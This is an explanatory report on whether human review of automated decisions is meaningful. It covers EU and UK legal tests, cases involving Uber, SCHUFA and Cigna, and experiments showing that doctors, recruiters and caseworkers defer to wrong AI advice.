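The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, including many that are never used to make decisions about individuals. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. These systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act. The oversight's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This aim comes closer to judging a review by its results than anything in the data protection tests.

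The detailed provisions in the European Commission's *Article 14* require that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. In Baum and Laux's terms, the stop button is a switch. Article 14 does not generally require a gate, so a high-risk system can comply without anyone approving each output.

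Unlike most of these tests, Article 14 explicitly names automation bias. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but a person can know about it and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. A company that sells such a system might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, and it doesn't control how many cases the buyer gives each overseer.

The Act does require a gate for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In the Detroit example, a single reviewer let through almost ten of every 100 wrong matches. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must agree, only about one gets through. They would also reject more correct matches. If each reviewer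 rejects 10% of those, the two together would reject 19%.

All of this depends on the two reviewers checking separately. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the number of wrong matches stays near ten despite the second signature. The same happens if a blurred photograph misleads them both. Law enforcement cases like Detroit's wrongful arrest may also be exempt from the two-person check. Holistic AI's *Article 14*, another copy of the text, includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate.

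Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date a few days beforehand. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

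There is still no settled way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether overseers press it in time requires watching them oversee a failing system.

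### Powers, procedures and results

The table compares the tests with the five conditions for a meaningful sign-off, and adds a row for evidence of results.

| | EU guidelines on Article 22 | ICO draft on Article 22A | Dutch guidance | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Real authority to override | Power to override an output or stop the system |
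| Information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | All relevant factors, including some the algorithm lacks | A design that allows effective oversight |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | AI literacy and training | Ability to understand the system and its output |
| Time and attention | No specific rule | No rule on workload | Manageable workload; interfaces that counter automation bias | Awareness of automation bias |
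| Review before the effect | Yes; later intervention is a separate safeguard | Yes, while the decision can still change | Appropriate timing | Required for biometric matches |
| Evidence of results | No measure | "Actual impact on the outcome", but no measure | Override rates | Aim of reducing risk, but no measure |

All four cover authority, information and competence. They differ most on time and attention, where only the Dutch guidance addresses how many cases a person has to handle. It is also the only one with a measure of what reviewers do. None sets a minimum catch rate.

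Part of the explanation is that a court usually has to judge one decision about one person, and a single approval is little evidence of how often the reviewer catches errors. A judge can establish whether the reviewer had the file, knew how to read it and was free to say no. A regulator inspecting a whole organisation could learn more by asking for an audit of hundreds of decisions, some of them wrong. The tests would be stronger if regulators routinely asked for such audits.

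Data protection law also has aims other than catching errors. The Dutch authority ties human intervention to dignity, and to having somebody consider a person's individual circumstances before making a decision with serious consequences for them. A caseworker who listens carefully and then confirms the refusal has done that, even if the conversation did not change the outcome. On this view, a review can have value for the person affected without being meaningful in the sense of changing outcomes. The argument is weaker for a reviewer who never speaks to anyone and spends ten seconds on each file.

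### Most software changes fall outside the tests

The UK rules and the EU's Article 22 apply only to significant decisions about people. A developer who approves an agent's change to the checkout code without reading it breaks neither, because the change does not decide anything about anyone. Some automatic outcomes also do not count as decisions by the system. The ICO explains that if a business has chosen which payment cards to accept, software that declines the others is only applying a rule that a person has already set. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a tool like IPIC, which follows rules written by officials but also ranks cases and recommends what to do about them.

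Suppose an agent rewrites the formula that a lender uses to score loan applicants. An engineer approves the pull request, and over the next month the software refuses 5,000 people. Each refusal is a significant decision about a person, but the engineer's approval is not. The lender also cannot count that approval as human involvement in the refusals, because the ICO excludes designing and building a system from such involvement. If the lender hires a clerk to check the refusals, the legal test applies to the clerk's review of each application but not to the engineer's review of the formula, where one mistake could affect all 5,000 people.

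Article 14 will apply to some systems that make no decisions about individuals, such as certain AI in critical infrastructure. But it covers people who oversee a system in use, and it does not set a standard for approving a code change before release. The Act's other rules, for companies that modify AI products, are more relevant to that kind of approval.

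## How courts and regulators have judged actual reviews

The legal tests mostly concern what a reviewer could have done, but in court the parties argue about what the reviewer actually did, and the result may depend on who has to prove it. Uber won a case on this question in 2021 and largely lost it on appeal in 2023, over the same review process.

### Uber's fraud team

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software first applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made each final decision, under instructions to consider facts besides the software's information.

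This review looks strong on paper because Uber could close an account only if both employees agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of the process and concluded that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber said that its staff in Krakow had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the court found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions or what qualifications and knowledge they had, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers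 or let them give their side. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. The reported reasoning does not mention how long the employees spent on each driver.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks, such as an innocent reason for a strange route, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer was willing to change the decision. The court had no evidence of how often such interviews changed the outcome, but was satisfied that this one could have.

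Uber told the news site TechCrunch that it was disappointed the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It pointed out that the lower court had accepted them, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. Uber has a point, because the court ruled that the company had failed to prove its case, not that its employees had clicked without reading. A careful review that leaves no evidence could fail in the same way. Still, only Uber could have produced evidence of how its employees reviewed these cases.

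The dispute continued over what Uber had to tell the drivers. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the District Court imposed the penalties in October 2023 because Uber had still not explained the automated part of the decisions to two drivers. According to the union, Uber had only provided more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed.

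The Court of Appeal gave two other judgments that day about drivers' requests for information, one on Uber and one on its competitor Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court treated as automated decisions across the three cases, including assigning rides and calculating prices and "fraud probability scores". Ola had to disclose meaningful information about how it used such scores.

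In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A company that proves its review was meaningful therefore also escapes the duty to explain the algorithm, even if the decision relied mostly on the algorithm. The driver whose request for information failed was the one Uber had interviewed. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which has granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated.

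In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case where human review was absent rather than symbolic. The authority found that from 2018 to 2022 Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention".

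Uber told Reuters that suspensions in fraud cases were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But drivers could not earn through Uber while suspended, and a later review could not restore the lost working time. Uber denies that it automated permanent deactivations, and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and there was no final ruling when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared in October.

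### The score that decided the loan

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach to human review in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a consumer credit because of his SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the consumer then asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of his data.

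In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the National Law Review reports. The court rejected the credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it had only calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and that the lender had made the decision.

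The decisive fact for the Court was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Any human review took place at the lender, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on what the staff there saw or how long they took. If lenders refuse 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, their staff can have corrected at most two wrong scores, however carefully they read the files.

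This comes closer than the Uber judgment to testing whether the outcome would have been the same without the reviewer. But frequent agreement between staff and scores cannot show whether the staff were careless or the scores were accurate. The Court also did not measure how often they agreed. It relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out.

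The ruling makes more sense as a decision about who owes the applicant an explanation. A lender that receives only a score may be unable to explain how SCHUFA calculated it. If only the lender's decision counted, a bank clerk could prevent the applicant from finding out just by confirming the result. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether an exemption in German law permitted this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

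### Green candidates and red candidates

The UK regulator, the ICO, found both real and nominal review within a single hiring process. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on automated recruitment, covers employers whose software scores each applicant for "fit". The software analyses written applications or skills tests, using weights the recruiter has set. Hiring managers see the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose who advances to the next stage.

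The ICO concluded that most of these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. They believed that the software only supported their decisions, since a manager made every selection. But the ICO frequently saw signs that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In the report's case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores, but starts with the green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as rubber-stamped, and therefore as solely automated.

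The manager has the same authority, information and training for every candidate. Only the attention differs, and the training materials would not show that.

An override rate for the whole process could hide this too. Suppose the software marks 200 applicants green and 800 red, and the manager reads the green applications closely and turns down 60. The manager has overridden 6% of the software's ratings, which looks like independent judgement. But the manager hasn't overridden any red ratings, so if 40 of the red applicants were good, all 40 were still rejected. An employer that monitors override rates needs a separate rate for the applicants the software marks red.

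These mistakes are also hard to discover. An employer soon finds out about a bad hire, but it rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Rejected applicants seldom know whether anyone read their answers.

The ICO lets employers choose between a meaningful review of every candidate and the safeguards for automated decisions. In its example of a meaningful review, a recruiter goes through everyone's scores and answers and considers other material, such as CVs. With thousands of applicants, this might take up most of the time the software was meant to save, so applying the safeguards is probably the more honest choice for an employer with that many.

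The regulator was studying employers' practices rather than ruling on a complaint, and the manager in the case study is an illustration. The regulator's findings are good evidence that managers paid unequal attention to candidates. But it did not report how many low-scoring candidates deserved to go further, so the findings do not show how many people missed out on a job as a result.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2 seconds

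In a proposed class action in California, patients allege that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), the doctors never opened the patients' files and denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code and picks out claims that do not meet the criteria in the company's coverage policies. A doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director then signs off on the denial.

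The 1.2-second figure comes from a March 2023 article by the news organisation ProPublica. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* explains that ProPublica took it from company documents. The complaint and most later reports repeat the figure, so they do not independently confirm it. Cigna calls it inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, but does not offer a different figure there. No court has ruled on whether the figure is right.

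An average can also mislead when people work in batches. A doctor who spent ten minutes scanning a list of 500 claims before approving all the denials would average 1.2 seconds per claim. Those ten minutes might be enough to notice that a whole category of claims was on the list by mistake, but not to consider each patient.

The number of denials is more informative than the average review time because it limits how long the doctors could have spent on each claim. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. A doctor who worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each. If the allegation is true, the reviews were very short even if the 1.2-second average is wrong.

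Cigna mainly argues that its doctors did not need long to review a claim. It says they looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed that the service was medically unnecessary. It also says that the policies already reflected the medical evidence and that the process was designed to speed up the approval of covered services. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that PxDx deals with common, relatively cheap tests and treatments and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Whether PxDx uses AI matters little to the quality of the review, since a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple rule as easily as that of an AI model.

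A quick review did little harm if Cigna's rules were nearly always right, because the doctors then had few wrongful denials to catch. But a diagnosis code leaves out much of what a patient's file contains. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information establishing medical necessity. For those patients, the first review lacked the information that mattered. They got a proper review only if they appealed, and many people may not bother to appeal over a cheap test.

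The patients also argue that California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care is medically necessary. They say signing a denial after about a second breaks the law even when the denial is correct. Cigna replies that the patients have not explained how checking claims against coverage limits could be unlawful.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim, which they had brought under the federal law on employee benefits. According to Cigna's summary of the order, the patients could not point to anything in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. Two other claims survived, one for breach of Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law. The judge did not decide whether the doctors' review was real.

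By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked for a schedule in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run from late October 2026 to March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the two share witnesses and documents.

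### Signs of a nominal review

An organisation can check its own records for the same warning signs. It can calculate how much working time its reviewers had per closed case, compare how often they opened the file when the software recommended refusal and when it recommended approval, and look for cases in which a reviewer changed the decision because of information the software did not have. If it finds no such changes among thousands of cases, the review is probably nominal, unless a separate audit finds that the software made almost no mistakes.

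Court cases are a poor guide to how often human reviews are nominal. People sue when they have lost something and suspect the process, so reviews that work well rarely reach court. Many nominal reviews don't reach court either, because the people affected see only a refusal. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. That figure leaves out employers who have a manager click "reject" and believe this counts as a review.

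None of these authorities measured what share of errors reviewers caught. The Cigna litigation could provide a rough estimate if the documents show how often the company reversed PxDx denials on appeal. That estimate would still omit wrongful denials that patients never challenged.

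## Deference to automated advice about people: experiments and field records

Judges and regulators have had to infer from paperwork and timings whether a reviewer would have stopped a wrong decision. Researchers can test this directly by giving people automated advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Most of these experiments involve doctors, because a scan or case history usually has a right answer to compare with the doctor's. A few involve hiring and lending.

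### The ironies of automation

Psychologists studied the problem in industrial plants and cockpits long before AI systems advised doctors and officials. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how a company installs automatic control in a plant because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

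Skills also fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have lost that expertise by the time it fails. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers often tried to keep operators alert by having them write readings in a log, but an operator can copy down a number without taking it in, just as a reviewer can sign a form without taking in what it says.

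People sometimes trust machines too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Researchers now call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard automated advice even when following it would give better results.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They found that people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system has not flagged and to act on wrong recommendations. Parasuraman and Manzey found this bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, which is a problem for legal tests that rely on training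 or awareness.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers simulated an AI product that suggested a rating for each image, and the radiologists believed it was a real new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

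Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The gap between right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm, because the right ones may have helped the radiologists do better than they would have alone. The simulated product was also wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases. A radiologist who noticed so many errors in a real product might stop relying on it, but radiologists might also check a more accurate product less carefully.

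A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, has a better baseline. Nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers judged the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Some of the false alarms marked harmless variations in the arteries, which an experienced reader has probably seen often. With only nine readers, one or two unusual people could account for much of the difference between the groups.

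Both studies suggest that experience, at least in the task itself, protects reviewers more than Parasuraman and Manzey's review implies. General training in AI may be less useful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

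Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average that includes three cases in which both groups received the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so the loss includes both the harm from bad advice and the lack of good advice. But the doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT and had been taught to doubt it, and they still did much worse when it was wrong.

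### When reviewers do worse than the AI alone

Researchers planted the errors in the mammogram and Pakistan experiments. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors an AI system made on its own. The researchers asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

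With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers.

The result looks different if we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA's proposals. The paper's counts make it possible to work out how often CORA was right and what the physicians did with its answers:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
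|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors (about 34%) and wrongly rejected 67 of its 644 correct proposals (about 10%). Because they introduced more errors than they removed, their final answers were less accurate than CORA's proposals, which were right 87.5% of the time.

These were exam questions, and a dermatologist with a real patient can look at the skin again or order a test. The count also weights all errors equally, while a hospital might accept several false rejections to avoid one dangerous treatment. Still, the physicians' review often changed outcomes, and on this measure it made them worse.

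False rejections would do more harm with a more accurate AI system. In the paper's tests without physicians, CORA running on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. Reviewers with the same catch rate and false rejection rate would remove about two of the seven errors in every 100 answers and introduce nearly ten new ones. However, reviewers might learn to trust a better system more, which would reduce the false rejections and probably the catch rate too.

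Other trials have found that doctors with AI do not reliably outperform AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several of them, describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

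### Reasons that make a wrong answer convincing

Physicians in the CORA study resisted wrong answers more often when they thought the citations didn't support them. In 48 decisions, a physician had answered correctly alone and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

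The physicians judged the citations themselves, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to see support for it in the source. The study therefore can't establish that the citations persuaded them, and its numbers are small. Still, physicians often saw support for answers that were wrong, which is a reason not to expect references to make review safe.

The way an AI system presents its answer can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with advice from a language model in different formats. With a plain answer, they followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When the model listed possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong top choice 63% to 80% of the time. The list may have looked more thorough,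 although one might expect it to encourage people to consider alternatives. The formats may also have led the model to make different mistakes, some harder to spot than others.

Physicians shown step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, about as often as those shown only the answer. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the effect.

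When a system makes a mistake, its own explanation is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that could expose the mistake. For example, a model might mistake a harmless shadow on a scan for a tumour and then describe the shadow's shape, size and position in accurate detail. That description gives the reviewer no more reason to think the shadow is a tumour.

### Rates that depend on what researchers count

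Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they use a different denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. They became less accurate with AI in 32 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6%. Only 12 of those readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

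The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so pathologists usually had no bad advice to follow. The 12 harmed readings are 10% of those 120, compared with 0.2% of all readings. The 10% rate is still far better than the mammogram results, but it does not capture every missed error because it excludes cases where the pathologist would also have been wrong without the AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. The important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct one in 38.

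The researchers divided the 38 harmful changes by all 560 assessments to get a rate of about 7%. Putting the experts under time pressure in some assessments did not change this rate, though their errors tended to be larger. The data were too limited for a proper statistical test, so the unchanged rate is only weak evidence that hurried reviewers defer no more often than others.

The same question about what to count arises with chatbots for social services. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in social services* that a caseworker at a charity may have to guide clients through a dozen or more programmes with complicated rules. An evaluation in Los Angeles, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, found that a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. This is a large benefit for clients, but it does not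 establish that the caseworkers could catch the chatbot's errors, because someone who copied every answer from a very accurate chatbot would improve just as much.

### Biased advice on hiring and lending

To show that a reviewer is deferring to an AI system and not just agreeing with it, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the advice.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose job candidates from résumés, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each person saw five candidates for a job. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

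HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI. With severely biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time. This is good evidence of deference because the equal rates without AI show that the advice changed participants' choices. It did so whether the AI favoured white or non-white candidates.

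An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much less agreement, but human oversight still did not prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

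Some professionals decided alone. Others had a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told each group which system it had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either system very often, and they followed the two equally often. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion.

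The professionals' choices still changed. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, and the generic system led professionals to discriminate against women and against Italians.

Advice can have this effect even if people usually reject it when they disagree. Suppose professionals deciding alone choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman. If an AI system's advice leads them to switch to the man in 40 of those 520 pairs, they now choose the woman in only 480. The advice changed 4% of the decisions but reversed which group had the advantage, and a regulator could not detect this from the override rate.

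The warning about discrimination did not make the professionals less likely to follow the generic system. Later interviews with 13 of them suggest some reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employers and put the company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they had no feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

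### Judges who disagree with scores

Field records show what officials do when the consequences are real, but they seldom show which recommendations were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research on American judges who receive scores estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Supporters expected these scores to reduce the number of people held before trial. Some studies found no reduction and others found a smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how far they followed the recommendations.

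The judges did not simply follow the risk scores, but their independence did not always make the results better or fairer. In one of the studies, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail.

A study of sentencing in Maryland comes closer to measuring a catch rate, because people had made mistakes in calculating some of the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. A reviewer can therefore be much better at catching errors in one direction than in the other. Although no algorithm made these errors, the judges faced much the same task as they would in reviewing an algorithm's recommendations.

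### The child-welfare workers who corrected a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues' paper provides the best field evidence that reviewers can resist wrong scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with public services. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation, but needed a supervisor's approval.

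A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, sometimes by recording a zero for items in a family's history that should have counted. The researchers later recalculated the scores with the correct inputs, so they could see how workers had responded to scores that were too high or too low. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Of all the reports labelled mandatory, workers sent 66% for investigation. When the label was a mistake, they sent 57% and overrode the other 43%, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

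Workers responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, they sent reports for investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

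The workers took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of those that qualified, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%.

These figures only approximate catch rates, because the recalculated score is a better estimate of risk but still an estimate, and a worker may have good reasons to investigate a family with a low score or leave alone one with a high score. But the results of the investigations support the hotline workers' judgement. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. These results cover only families the county investigated, so they don't measure how many children at risk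 the hotline workers missed.

The evidence is weaker for the kind of mistake a sign-off is supposed to stop. Workers acted on more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels, only nine percentage points below the rate for all mandatory labels. They needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label but not to investigate a family with a low score, which may have discouraged them from overriding more.

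### What those workers had

The hotline workers had information besides the score. They heard the call themselves and could look up the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. A worker who found three earlier reports about a family had good reason to doubt a low score, even without knowing that the tool had counted those reports as zero.

Most of the experiments gave participants no comparable source of information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals the same facts about each applicant that the AI could use. The radiologists had the whole mammogram but no separate report on the patient that might have contradicted the suggestion.

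The workers had also made these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same concern about automated plants. The hotline workers also had time to look at the records, and the tool gave them a number without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault by listing the false zeros, or it might have satisfied the workers so that they didn't open the records.

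De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these factors by examining the process and talking to county staff. They could not remove any one factor to test its effect, so we do not know which mattered most. The type of fault may also have helped, because anyone who opens the file can easily notice a missing family history. If the tool had instead given too much weight to poverty, every input would have matched the records.

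### The conditions these studies tested

Of the five conditions for a meaningful sign-off, researchers varied information most often. They changed the format of advice, added explanations or warned people about bias, but all of this information came from the AI system or described it. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had a source the AI had not used with reviewers who lacked it, although access to such a source is a likely reason for the hotline workers' success.

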